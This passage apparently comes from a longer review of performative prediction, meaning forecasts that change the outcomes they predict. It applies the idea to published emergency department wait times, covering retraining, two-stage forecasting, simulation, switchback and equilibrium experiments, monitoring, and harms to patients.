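In that example, a higher forecast raises the outcome, so memory and reaction push the same way. With waits, a higher forecast lowers the outcome, and memory can help. Brown and colleagues also describe a population that moves only a share δ of the way towards its new state in each round. Suppose the town's real gap moves a tenth of the way to its new level before the next refit. If the town publishes the latest gap in full every time, it gets the same sequence as in the table above, because the queue's slow response has the same effect as the small step. If the town instead waited for the queues to settle before publishing the full gap, the forecasts would diverge. The slow response helps only if the published gap is up to date, and a display that lags behind the queue can still cause swings.

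Patients may also differ in how soon they react. Brown and colleagues model a population in which some groups respond to the current model and others to earlier ones, and prove that retraining converges if the reaction is weak enough. In their simulation of three groups of 18,357 loan applicants each, refitting after every round reached a stable model sooner, but waiting until every group had responded to the current model required fewer refits. They acknowledge that there is no clear way to check in practice whether a population's reactions follow a fixed rule, which they call a transition map. The guarantees therefore apply to a hospital only if its patients react in a steady and moderate way.

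### When no single forecast is stable

A stable forecast may not exist if patients' responses change abruptly. In the earlier example, everyone avoids a hospital that shows more than 60 minutes, and the wait is 90 minutes if they come and 20 if they don't. With repeated retraining, the published forecast would alternate between 90 and 20 forever. Even when responses are smooth, a single stable model can be too hard to compute if patients react strongly.

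Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, get around this by letting the forecaster pick at random from several models. The models come from a "no-regret" algorithm, which updates a model so that its long-run average error is no worse than that of the best fixed model chosen with hindsight. Under common conditions, gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps after each new record, is a no-regret algorithm. If the forecaster keeps every model the algorithm produced and draws one at random each time, the mixture is stable, however people react. The result also covers populations with memory.

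In the example with jumps, the hospital could publish 60 minutes on four evenings out of seven and 61 on the other three. The average wait would be (4 × 90 + 3 × 20)/7 = 60 minutes, and no single forecast would do noticeably better on those seven evenings. But the display would be wrong by 30 or 41 minutes every time. The guarantee is very general, but it ensures only that retraining won't keep reacting to changes that its own forecasts caused, not that the forecasts will be useful.

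### A two-stage method for time series

Those results concern many rounds of publishing and refitting. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Time-Series Forecasting*, deal with reactions to a single forecast. They start from the idea that people need time to react. For example, a forecast of many COVID-19 deaths leads people to stay at home, and deaths fall some weeks later.

They call inputs that can change in response to forecasts *performative features*. For COVID-19, these include how much people move around but not the age structure of the population. An ordinary model predicts deaths from past movement, whereas theirs first predicts future movement and then uses that to predict deaths.

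1. Slide the series for each performative feature along the series to be predicted, and find the delay at which they match best. The match is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two series are exactly proportional and −1 when they are exactly opposite. A strong negative match counts as much as a positive one.
2. Train a recurrent neural network, a network that reads a series one step at a time, to predict the feature that far ahead. Zhao and colleagues call the result the *delayed response*.
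3. Train a second model to predict the target from the delayed response, the target's own past and the inputs that don't react. The software trains both models together, and the quantity it minimises is the sum of their squared errors.

They tested the method on forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in the United States, up to eight weeks ahead, and of road traffic in Los Angeles, in five-minute steps up to two hours ahead. For the traffic data, the performative features were readings from neighbouring sensors. They combined the method with five existing forecasting models and compared it with ordinary training and with four techniques for data that change over time.

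Compared with ordinary training, the two-stage method cut errors by an average of 37.1% for COVID-19 and 12.8% for traffic. It had the lowest error in 19 of 20 comparisons. In a second test, which refitted the models as new data came in, errors fell by 16.3% and 18.9%. The forecasts also followed rises and falls better, with correlations 47.9% and 67.1% higher. The difference was clearest in January 2022, when deaths from the Omicron variant were about to peak. For one model, a Transformer, the relative error over the next eight weeks was 41% with ordinary training and 16% with the two-stage method.

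These gains are large, but they may not come from feedback. The tests used past records, so nobody saw the method's forecasts. Zhao and colleagues also didn't include published forecasts among the inputs, so they could not separate people who stayed home because of a forecast from people who stayed home because their neighbours were ill. Movement is a good early sign of deaths in either case. The experiments therefore show that predicting an early sign first helps to predict the target.

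For an emergency department, the same design would first predict how many people will be waiting when a patient arrives, and then how long that patient will wait. Adapting the design this way requires several changes.

The first stage has to take the published waits as inputs. In the earlier example of three evenings with the same queue at 6 p.m., a network given only past queues would predict the same queue for all three.

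The delay cannot be one fixed number, because patients live at different distances and a new arrival affects other people's waits for longer when the queue is long. Zhao and colleagues, however, assume that the delay found in training still holds later. The matching step could also find the wrong delay, because waits at most EDs peak some time after arrivals do, whether or not anyone reads the website. The hospital would need to subtract the usual daily pattern and then look at how arrivals respond to changes in the display.

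The neighbouring hospitals need a joint model because a patient who leaves one queue joins another. The traffic data are the closest match, since a car that leaves one road appears on another. Improving the first stage could reduce errors considerably. When Zhao and colleagues gave the second stage the true future traffic readings, errors fell by 56.3% on average for all but one of the models.

### Learning the reaction from data

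Both the small-step method and the two-stage method work better if the hospital knows how strongly patients react. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues propose a second model, M(x, w), that predicts the real wait from the state of the hospital, x, and the published wait, w. The hospital could then use M to test a display before putting it into use. For tonight's queue, it would look for the self-consistent forecast, which is the w at which M(x, w) = w.

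*When Prediction Shapes the Future* (2026) argues that forecasters should store the prediction, the action and the observation together, instead of only the series of outcomes. To fit such a model, a hospital would therefore record the waits displayed at every site with the time of each change, where each patient went, and how long each patient then waited. Storing each patient's home district and the unrounded forecast would also help.

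| Way to learn the reaction | Data it needs | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Use the logged display as an input | Displays, state of the queues and waits | The display varied for reasons other than the queue |
| Compare forecasts on either side of a rounding threshold | Forecasts before rounding, displays and arrivals | Sites just above and just below the threshold are otherwise alike |
| Add small random changes to the display | The random change, displays and arrivals | The changes last long enough for patients to see them and travel |
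| Fit a choice model and simulate | Home districts, displays, choices, treatment times and staffing | Patients keep choosing by the same rule |

The first method often fails because the software calculates the display from the queue, so the two always move together. The theory of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also assumes that the mix of cases is fixed. A website that changes who comes to the ED violates this assumption, so the model should predict arrivals as well as waits.

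The rounding thresholds that Strobel used in Niagara show how patients react when the published wait jumps by half an hour, but only at a few values. Estimating the effect of a change from 40 to 50 minutes therefore requires interpolation, which is reasonable if patients react in proportion to the change and wrong if they mostly care whether the wait is over an hour.

Small random changes to the published wait work at any value, and they give a result quickly if many people use the display. Suppose the town adds 5 minutes to A's published wait in some randomly chosen hours and subtracts 5 in others. If everyone reads the display, the 10-minute difference changes A's share of patients by about 4 percentage points. By the standard formula for comparing two shares, the town would need about 4,500 patients for an 80% chance of detecting this change, or 19 days at ten patients an hour. If patients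 used the display and responded to it as they do in Hong Kong, the change would be about 0.2 percentage points, and the town would need about 1.5 million patients, or 17 years. Adding and subtracting 30 minutes instead would cut this to about half a year, but the town would be deliberately publishing waits that were badly wrong.

Small random changes measure strong feedback well but weak feedback badly, which matters little because weak feedback hardly affects the forecasts. A hospital could keep making small random changes indefinitely and look for an effect only once the website becomes popular.

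Any estimate describes the people who have used the display so far. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a model can learn about all of an app's potential users from its existing ones when both react to its predictions. In the worst case, the existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. The analysis also shows that the more a model changes the world, the less it can learn from it. In Hong Kong, an advertising campaign would bring in people who are older and sicker than the display's usual users, and the existing estimates might not fit them.

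### Finding the forecast by simulation

The last method in the table does the trial and error on a computer instead of in the hospital. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that if a model's owner knows the reaction well enough to simulate it, they can retrain the model in the simulation for as many rounds as necessary.

For a city's EDs, the software would start from the present queues and the patients already on the road. It would propose a forecast for each hospital and simulate the next few hours many times, with simulated patients who read the forecasts and choose a hospital by a fitted rule, such as the one that Park and colleagues estimated. If the average simulated waits differed from the forecasts, the software would move the forecasts part of the way towards those averages and simulate again. Once they agreed, the hospitals would publish the forecasts. If waits vary by about an hour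 from one run to the next, the average of 400 runs is typically within 3 minutes of the average that unlimited runs would give.

The forecast depends on the fitted rule for how patients react, so errors in that rule affect it. If the town's software assumes that patients react twice as strongly as they do, it would publish a gap of about 5 minutes, and the real gap would be 35. If it assumes that they react half as strongly, it would publish 17 minutes, and B's wait would turn out 28 minutes *longer* than A's. Both forecasts are poor, but the average wait over all patients would be 56 minutes in the first case and 54 in the second, compared with 74 without a display and 50 at best. A rough estimate of patients' reactions is therefore enough to shorten waits, but an accurate forecast requires a good estimate.

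A simulation can also leave out a reaction, as the choice model of Park and colleagues does with patients who stay at home. That model was also fitted to data from when Hong Kong displayed 95th-percentile waits. Patients may give more weight to an hour of median wait, because it is closer to what they will experience.

### Reactions and outside change together

Waits also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the display. An epidemic fills the ED, a clinic nearby closes or, as in an example from Fybish and Susnjak, the population grows older. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) treats the total change in the data as the sum of an outside part and a part that depends on the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study what retraining achieves when both are present. In round t, the data come from

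D_t(θ) = (1−α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t,

where P_t is an outside distribution that ignores the model and α_t is its share, between 0 and 1.

The stable model now moves, so retraining can only track it. Lee and Zrnic prove that retraining tracks it if ε < γ/((1−α)L), where α is the smallest share of the data in any round that the model does not affect. For squared error, the condition is ε < 1/(1−α). A larger α therefore lets retraining tolerate a stronger reaction. With a reaction as strong as the town's, at least 80% of the data would have to be unaffected by the model.

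They measure success by regret, the total extra error over all rounds compared with the model that was stable in each round. Under their condition, regret is at most a constant times the starting distance plus the total distance the stable model moves. If a flu season shifts the stable forecast and conditions then stop changing, the extra error is limited, but if conditions change sharply every week, the bound keeps growing and the guarantee is of little use. Hardt adds that when outside conditions repeat on a regular cycle and feedback is weak enough, retraining settles into one repeating cycle of forecasts, which suits a hospital with a steady weekly pattern.

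Lee and Zrnic also analyse an algorithm that, much like the small random changes above, tries slightly altered models to see how the data shift. It is designed to find the optimal model in each round, and its guarantee requires the performative risk to be convex (bowl-shaped, with no false low points).

Small steps keep the town's forecasts from diverging, but they also make the forecasts slow to follow outside change. If the self-consistent gap grows by 2 minutes every round, a display that moves a tenth of the way each time ends up about 3 minutes behind, and one that moves a fiftieth of the way ends up about 16 minutes behind.

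Queues also break the assumption, in the formula for D_t(θ), that a larger share of outside change weakens the reaction and makes retraining safer. In a queue, more outside demand makes the reaction stronger, because each patient who switches has a larger effect on a fuller hospital. If flu raises the town's arrivals by 5%, from 10 to 10.5 an hour, the self-consistent gap rises only from 10 minutes to 11, but β goes from −5.1 to −9.4 and the largest safe step falls from 0.33 to 0.19. A step of 0.25 would work in an ordinary week but diverge in a flu week, while a step of 0.1 would work in both.

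## How should a published forecast be tested and monitored once patients use it?

Even a model trained to allow for patients' reactions depends on assumptions about those reactions. A hospital can check the assumptions in a simulation before it publishes anything, in an experiment when it launches the display, and in its own records afterwards. An experiment that shows the forecast to a random half of patients and compares their waits with everyone else's can mislead, because both halves join the same queues. It can miss most of a real benefit, or find a benefit in a display that would overload a hospital if every patient saw it.

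### Testing with simulated patients

A test on past records leaves out patients' reactions to the new forecast. In the town with two hospitals, such a test would rate a forecast of 110 and 30 minutes above one of 55 and 45, although only the second comes true once patients see it. Zou and colleagues argue that researchers should judge forecasting methods by their effects on patients' behaviour and on the whole network. They also want health systems to set accuracy standards that a display must meet before publication. Those standards would have to account for patients' reactions, or a method could meet them and still fail in use.

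A closed-loop test includes patients' reactions to the forecast. Simulated patients read the display and choose a hospital, their arrivals change the queues, and the software computes the next forecast from those queues. The simulator needs to include doctors who can fall behind, which the Oxford simulation did not.

The simulator should first reproduce the hospitals' records, as Zou and colleagues' simulator did for a display with no users. A stricter check would be to simulate a past change, such as Hong Kong's move to separate times for each urgency category, and see whether the simulated patients switch hospitals as the real ones did.

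The hospital should test each forecasting method against several possible patient responses, since it can't know the real one in advance. Suppose one method cuts the mean wait by 10 minutes when 5% of patients use the forecast but adds 40 minutes when 60% do, while another cuts it by 6 minutes in both cases. The second is probably the better choice, because use can rise after launch even if the hospital doesn't want it to.

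Monitoring should record more than forecast error, and the mean wait can be misleading too. Suppose a department's only doctor can treat 6 patients an hour, and 2 urgent and 3 less urgent patients arrive each hour. The doctor sees urgent patients first but does not interrupt a treatment already under way. The standard formulas then give mean waits of 12.5 minutes for urgent patients and 75 for the others. If a short published wait raises less urgent arrivals from 3 to 3.5 an hour, the mean wait over all patients rises from 50 minutes to 110, but urgent patients wait only about a minute longer.

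Urgent patients lose far more than less urgent ones when they drive 20 minutes past the nearest ED to avoid a posted wait that would not have applied to them. Hospital records leave out this extra travel time because they measure waits from arrival. A simulator should therefore measure the time from leaving home to treatment, separately for each urgency level, along with the spread of waits and the share of patients who leave without being seen (LWBS).

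### Why an ordinary trial misleads

A standard medical trial assumes that treating one patient has no effect on the others. Wager and Xu (2019), in *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, describe what happens when this is false. If a city tests a toll on a few drivers, some stay at home, the roads clear a little, and other people drive more. The test then overstates how much traffic a toll on everyone would remove.

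A trial of a published forecast has the same problem. Suppose the town shows a self-consistent forecast to a random half of its patients while the other half follow their habits. The waits settle at about 60 minutes at A and 43 at B.

| Who sees the forecast | Share who go to A | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 55% | 74 minutes |
| Half: patients who see it | 48% | 51 minutes |
| Half: patients who don't | 55% | 52 minutes |
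| Everybody | 51% | 50.5 minutes |

The trial shows a benefit of about one minute, but publishing the forecast to everybody saves more than 23 minutes. Patients in the trial who never saw the forecast also waited less, because those who moved to B shortened the queue at A.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the town shows the old figures, 110 and 30 minutes, to only 2% of patients. Most of them go to B, and on average they wait about 20 minutes less than everyone else. A town that relied on this result would publish the figures to everyone and send 7.6 patients an hour to a hospital that can treat 6.

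*Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Wager and Xu, 2021) distinguishes a treatment's direct effect on the people who receive it from its indirect effect on everyone through the market they share. It shows that a standard randomised trial can measure the direct effect but not the indirect one. In the half-and-half trial, the direct effect was one minute, and nearly all of the benefit was indirect.

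Jia, Johari and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues*, measured this bias in a simulated data centre with 20 servers. A dispatcher looks at either two or three servers, picked at random, and sends each job to the one with the shortest queue. The table shows how much longer jobs take when the dispatcher looks at two servers instead of three, in units of the average job length. In the last two columns, the dispatcher also waits for the servers to report their queues, so looking at a third server takes extra time.

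| Load | True effect | Ordinary trial | True effect, slow reports | Ordinary trial, slow reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.21 | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.23 | −0.02 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

The trial misses more of the effect as the servers get busier. With slow reports and a load of 80% or 90%, the worse policy even looks better in the trial. Repeating the trial would not reveal the error, because the result hardly varied between runs. EDs differ from data centres, but they also run at high loads and use delayed information.

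### Switching the display on and off

One solution is to randomise whole regions that few patients leave, such as Niagara. The sample size is then the number of regions. Wager and Xu give the example of a company with 200 million customers in 100 countries, which has a sample of only 100 if it randomises by country.

A switchback experiment needs only one region. The display is on for everyone in some periods, chosen at random, and off for everyone in the others. Agricultural researchers used the idea in the 1930s and 1940s, alternating the diets of dairy cows and measuring their milk. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021), a study of computer networks, explains the advantage over a before-and-after comparison. That comparison is valid only if nothing else changed, and in the study by Xie and Youash the seasons changed. A switchback is valid as long as other changes don't happen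 to line up with the on and off periods.

A switchback experiment, which alternates periods with the display on and off, is vulnerable to carryover. When the display goes off, the queues it produced are still there and affect the measurements for the next period. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, assume that the influence of the past fades exponentially. If it fades by a factor of e every two hours, about 5% is left after six hours. They found that the error of a simple switchback shrinks only with the cube root of the experiment's length, so halving the error takes eight times as long. Discarding the data from a suitable "burn-in" period after each switch makes the error shrink almost with the square root, so halving it takes a little over four times as long.

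Longer periods also reduce carryover. Jia and colleagues ran switchbacks in a case where the true effect was 0.56. The estimate was 0.26 with periods of 10 average job lengths, 0.44 with 50 and 0.50 with 100. With ten-minute treatments, 100 job lengths is nearly 17 hours. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a way to estimate from the data how long carryover lasts.

For an ED, a day seems a sensible switchback period, and a switch at about 4 a.m. would come when many departments have cleared most of their queue. *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) supports one-day periods with a simulator that uses half-hourly arrival rates from a hospital's 2004 ED records. They did relatively well there in standard switchbacks, perhaps because arrivals vary more within a day than between days.

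Whether the experiment is practical depends on the size of the effect. Suppose daily mean waits vary with a standard deviation of 25 minutes after allowing for the day of the week. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 22-minute gain that Zou and colleagues simulated for perfect forecasts and full take-up, a hospital network would need about 20 days with the display and 20 without. To detect a gain of 4 minutes, roughly what Park and colleagues expected from a better display and 15% take-up, it would need more than three years in all.

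A display that vanishes every few days would also annoy patients and could stop them from getting used to checking it. The network could instead alternate between two forecasting methods, so patients always see a figure. That comparison would show which method is better, but not whether either is better than no display.

### Varying the display slightly

Wager and Xu propose a different approach for systems where people affect one another only through a few totals, such as the amount of traffic on a road. The experimenter gives each person a slightly different price, measures how each responds, and uses a model to calculate what would happen if the price changed for everyone. The price differences are small and balanced, so they hardly disturb the system.

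Li and colleagues worked this out for a single queue. For a hospital, the equivalent would be an app that adds 5 minutes to the forecast on a random half of phones and subtracts 5 on the rest. Both groups face the same queue, so a difference in their arrivals measures the direct response. To get from there to the queue, Li and colleagues use the balance behind the formula for the mean wait, that a line grows from k people to k+1 as often as it shrinks back:

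λₖπₖ = μπₖ₊₁.

Here πₖ is the share of time with k people present, λₖ is the arrival rate when k people are present and μ is the treatment rate. Once we know from the experiment how λₖ responds, these equations give the new share of time at every queue length. For example, a department that receives 5 patients an hour and can treat 6 has 5 people present on average. If adding 10 minutes to every displayed forecast would cut arrivals by 2% at every queue length, the average would fall by 11%, to about 4.5.

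In the simulator with ED arrival rates, this method had a smaller error than any switchback that Li and colleagues tried. It did best when they estimated the queue's behaviour separately for each six-hour window. Researchers can choose that window after the experiment, but they have to fix the length of a switchback period beforehand.

The simulated customers responded to a price and immediately joined a single queue, whereas patients compare several hospitals and then travel to one. A hospital version would therefore need equations for several queues and for patients who are still travelling. It would also need to show forecasts on private screens, because a billboard shows everyone the same number.

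### What to record after launch

The log of displayed waits that helps with retraining is also useful for monitoring, and the hospital should add the software version and the number of page views to it. Page views show when people look and which sites they compare, but not how many act on the displayed waits. To estimate that, staff could ask a random sample of walk-in patients whether they checked the display and where they would otherwise have gone. If 3% of 400 patients say the display changed their choice, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points.

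The software can later compute the error of each forecast, meaning the real wait minus the forecast, for patients who arrived one typical journey time after it was published. The sign of the error matters as much as its size.

| Cause | Real wait at A | Real wait at B |
|---|---|---|
| Flu across the town | Longer than forecast | Longer than forecast |
| A doctor absent at B | About as forecast | Longer than forecast |
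| Patients switched from A to B | Shorter than forecast | Longer than forecast |

The last pattern can also appear when nobody reads the display, because an unusually long or short queue tends to drift back towards its average. The hospital should therefore check whether the pattern is stronger when many people view the page.

A firmer test is to vary the display on a schedule. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) assign predictions to groups of cases in a checkerboard pattern, swap them after a fixed time, and check whether the cases change after each swap. In their experiments with computer-generated data, the method raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs and often missed weak effects unless the time between swaps was long. A town could do the same with the small changes it uses to measure patients' reactions, reversing them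 every few weeks. Patients' reactions would follow that schedule, which would help distinguish them from the effects of flu.

For people already in the waiting room, an ordinary randomised test is more useful, because leaving is largely each patient's own decision. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, estimate how many people such a test needs in each of two groups:

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀+α₁) − (α₀+α₁)²] / [2(α₀−α₁)²],

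where α₀ and α₁ are the chances of the outcome under the two predictions. Suppose 2.7% of patients leave when the screen shows a median forecast and 3.7% when it shows a higher percentile. The formula gives about 2,400 patients in each group. At that size the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the test would succeed about half the time, and an 80% chance takes twice as many patients. If the rates were 2.7% and 2.8%, the formula would require about 205,000 in each group, more than the three EDs on Hong Kong Island see in a year.

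There is little evidence on the direction of this effect. *myED* (2023), a conference talk, described a live announcement system at one emergency department that reduced the rate of patients leaving without being seen and raised satisfaction. *Availability of Emergency Department Wait Times Information* (Calder-Sprackman, Kwok and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 240 waiting patients in Ottawa, and 19% said a long posted wait would make them more likely to leave.

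When patients swing between two hospitals that both have a line, the gap between the hospitals reverses after about twice the age of the figures patients see. If those figures are two hours old, the hospital could compare the gap now with the gap four hours ago, after subtracting the usual gap for each hour. A strong negative correlation between the two that grows as more patients use the forecast would suggest that patients are causing the swings.

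The hospital also has to decide which changes should trigger an alarm. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023) compared six monitoring procedures in simulations and found that the choice of procedure affects how quickly an alarm comes and what it means. Monitoring more sites also produces more false alarms. If 18 hospitals each check their mean error weekly and raise an alarm when it is two standard deviations from normal, there will be nearly one false alarm a week across all of them. With three standard deviations, there will be about one every five months, but real problems will take longer to detect.

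### When to show less

Before launch, the network should agree on what will make it scale back or withdraw the display, for example forecast errors above a set limit, repeated swings or fewer urgent arrivals. The mildest step is to stop advertising the display, so that take-up doesn't grow while staff fix the forecast.

A second option is to replace minutes with "quiet" and "busy". This removes small differences that patients might overreact to, but many people may change hospitals at once when the label changes. Separate thresholds help a little by keeping the label from switching back and forth. For example, a hospital could become "busy" at 90 minutes and "quiet" again only below 60. A hospital could also show the usual wait for that hour and weekday. Like a very long average, this figure can't cause swings within an evening, but it doesn't show when a night is unusual.

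If the network withdraws live figures, it should do so at all sites together, because a blank space beside one hospital might make patients think it has closed. Patients already on the road will still arrive, so the queues will respond only after the time a typical journey takes.

### Who could be harmed

The most serious worry is that a long posted wait keeps a sick person away. In *Advertising Emergency Department Wait Times*, Weiner describes a hypothetical man with chest discomfort who sees a billboard showing 60 minutes, drives on towards a hospital ten miles further away, and dies of a cardiac arrest on the road. Weiner adds that nobody could ever prove such a case. But Calder-Sprackman and colleagues cite a study of 617,011 patients who left Ontario EDs without being seen, which found no higher short-term risk of death or other serious harm. In *Displaying emergency patient estimated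 wait times*, an Australian study, 51 of 52 consumers said they would still seek care during long waits.

These findings don't settle the question, because the Ontario records leave out people who never set out for a hospital, and the Australian respondents reported only what they intended to do. Strobel's estimate that very long waits deter the sickest patients in Niagara is also weak, but the possible harm is grave enough to justify precautions that cost almost nothing. ACEP recommends a disclaimer that posted waits do not apply to life-threatening illness, such as chest pain. The disclaimer would work best above the figures, where a frightened person will see it first.

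The display also changes waits for people who don't use it. In the half-and-half trial, people who went to A out of habit waited 60 minutes instead of 110, while those who habitually went to B waited 43 instead of 30. Walker, Potter and colleagues (2022), in *Visualising emergency department wait times*, note that ED patients are more likely to come from under-served groups and differ in language and in how easily they read data. A phone line that gives the same forecasts in several languages would help, although someone without a car could still do little with the forecasts. In Ottawa, 81% of patients wanted to know the wait before they came, but fewer than half chose a website as the best way to find out.

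Patients who use a forecast can also end up worse off. Weiner describes a woman with a sore throat who goes to an ED advertising a 30-minute wait. A multi-car crash happens as she arrives, and she waits two hours. No forecaster could have prevented that, but a display that gave a range would have warned her that the wait might be much longer. A forecast that sometimes fails can still be useful, and 86% of the Ottawa patients said that knowing waits would help them manage work, childcare or transport. But if users regularly find longer queues than the display showed, the cause is more likely to be the display than bad luck.

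Some hospitals want more patients, and ACEP reported in 2012 that a short advertised wait could draw visits from competitors, though a billboard could cost as much as $10,000 a month. Healthcare Dive described a television station's investigation, which found that several Florida hospitals posted grossly inaccurate waits. Ndumele, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization of US Hospital Advertising and Association With Hospital Performance, 2008-2016*, found that almost half of more than 4,500 US hospitals advertised to consumers, and that advertising had no clear association with performance. Their data cover hospital advertising of every kind, so they provide little evidence on whether hospitals post honest waits.

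The argument for advertising waiting times is that a public promise can force a hospital to improve. ACEP notes that a hospital which guarantees a doctor within 30 minutes may have to speed up its laboratory and free beds sooner. But a hospital can also meet the promise by giving patients a hurried first look without shortening the total visit. An outside auditor could check for this by comparing saved copies of the displayed forecasts with the times when patients saw a qualified clinician and went home. Consistently low forecasts would deserve particular attention at a site that earns money from each extra visit.

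### Recommending a hospital instead

A published forecast gives everyone the same information, so the hospital can't control how many people respond, whereas a direct recommendation can go to only as many people as necessary. To balance the town's hospitals, half a patient an hour has to move from A to B, which is one in eleven of those who would go to A. If half of patients follow the advice, an app would need to recommend B to two in eleven. It could also record who received the recommendation and count them as on their way when calculating the next one.

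Ambulance crews already direct patients in a similar way, using a protocol to choose an ED. Zou and colleagues want mature systems to move from prediction to software that recommends actions and allows for patients' choices, but they did not simulate such software.

Recommending a hospital raises an ethical problem that publishing forecasts mostly avoids. When the town's patients are evenly split, the wait is 50 minutes at both hospitals, so a person asked to switch gains nothing and may have to drive further, while other patients benefit. To be honest, the app's operators would have to tell patients this or offer them something in return, such as a reserved time at B.

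A system that recommends an ED would also need to know that the patient is well enough to travel, which means asking about symptoms and taking some responsibility for the answer. A published forecast leaves that judgment to the patient, who may get it wrong. An app run by one hospital group also has a reason to recommend the group's own sites. Weiner mentions a US hospital system that posted other EDs' waits in its waiting room so that patients could leave for a nearby affiliated hospital. A regional health authority that runs all the EDs has less reason to favour one, so it would be a better place to try recommendations, starting with patients whose complaints are clearly minor.
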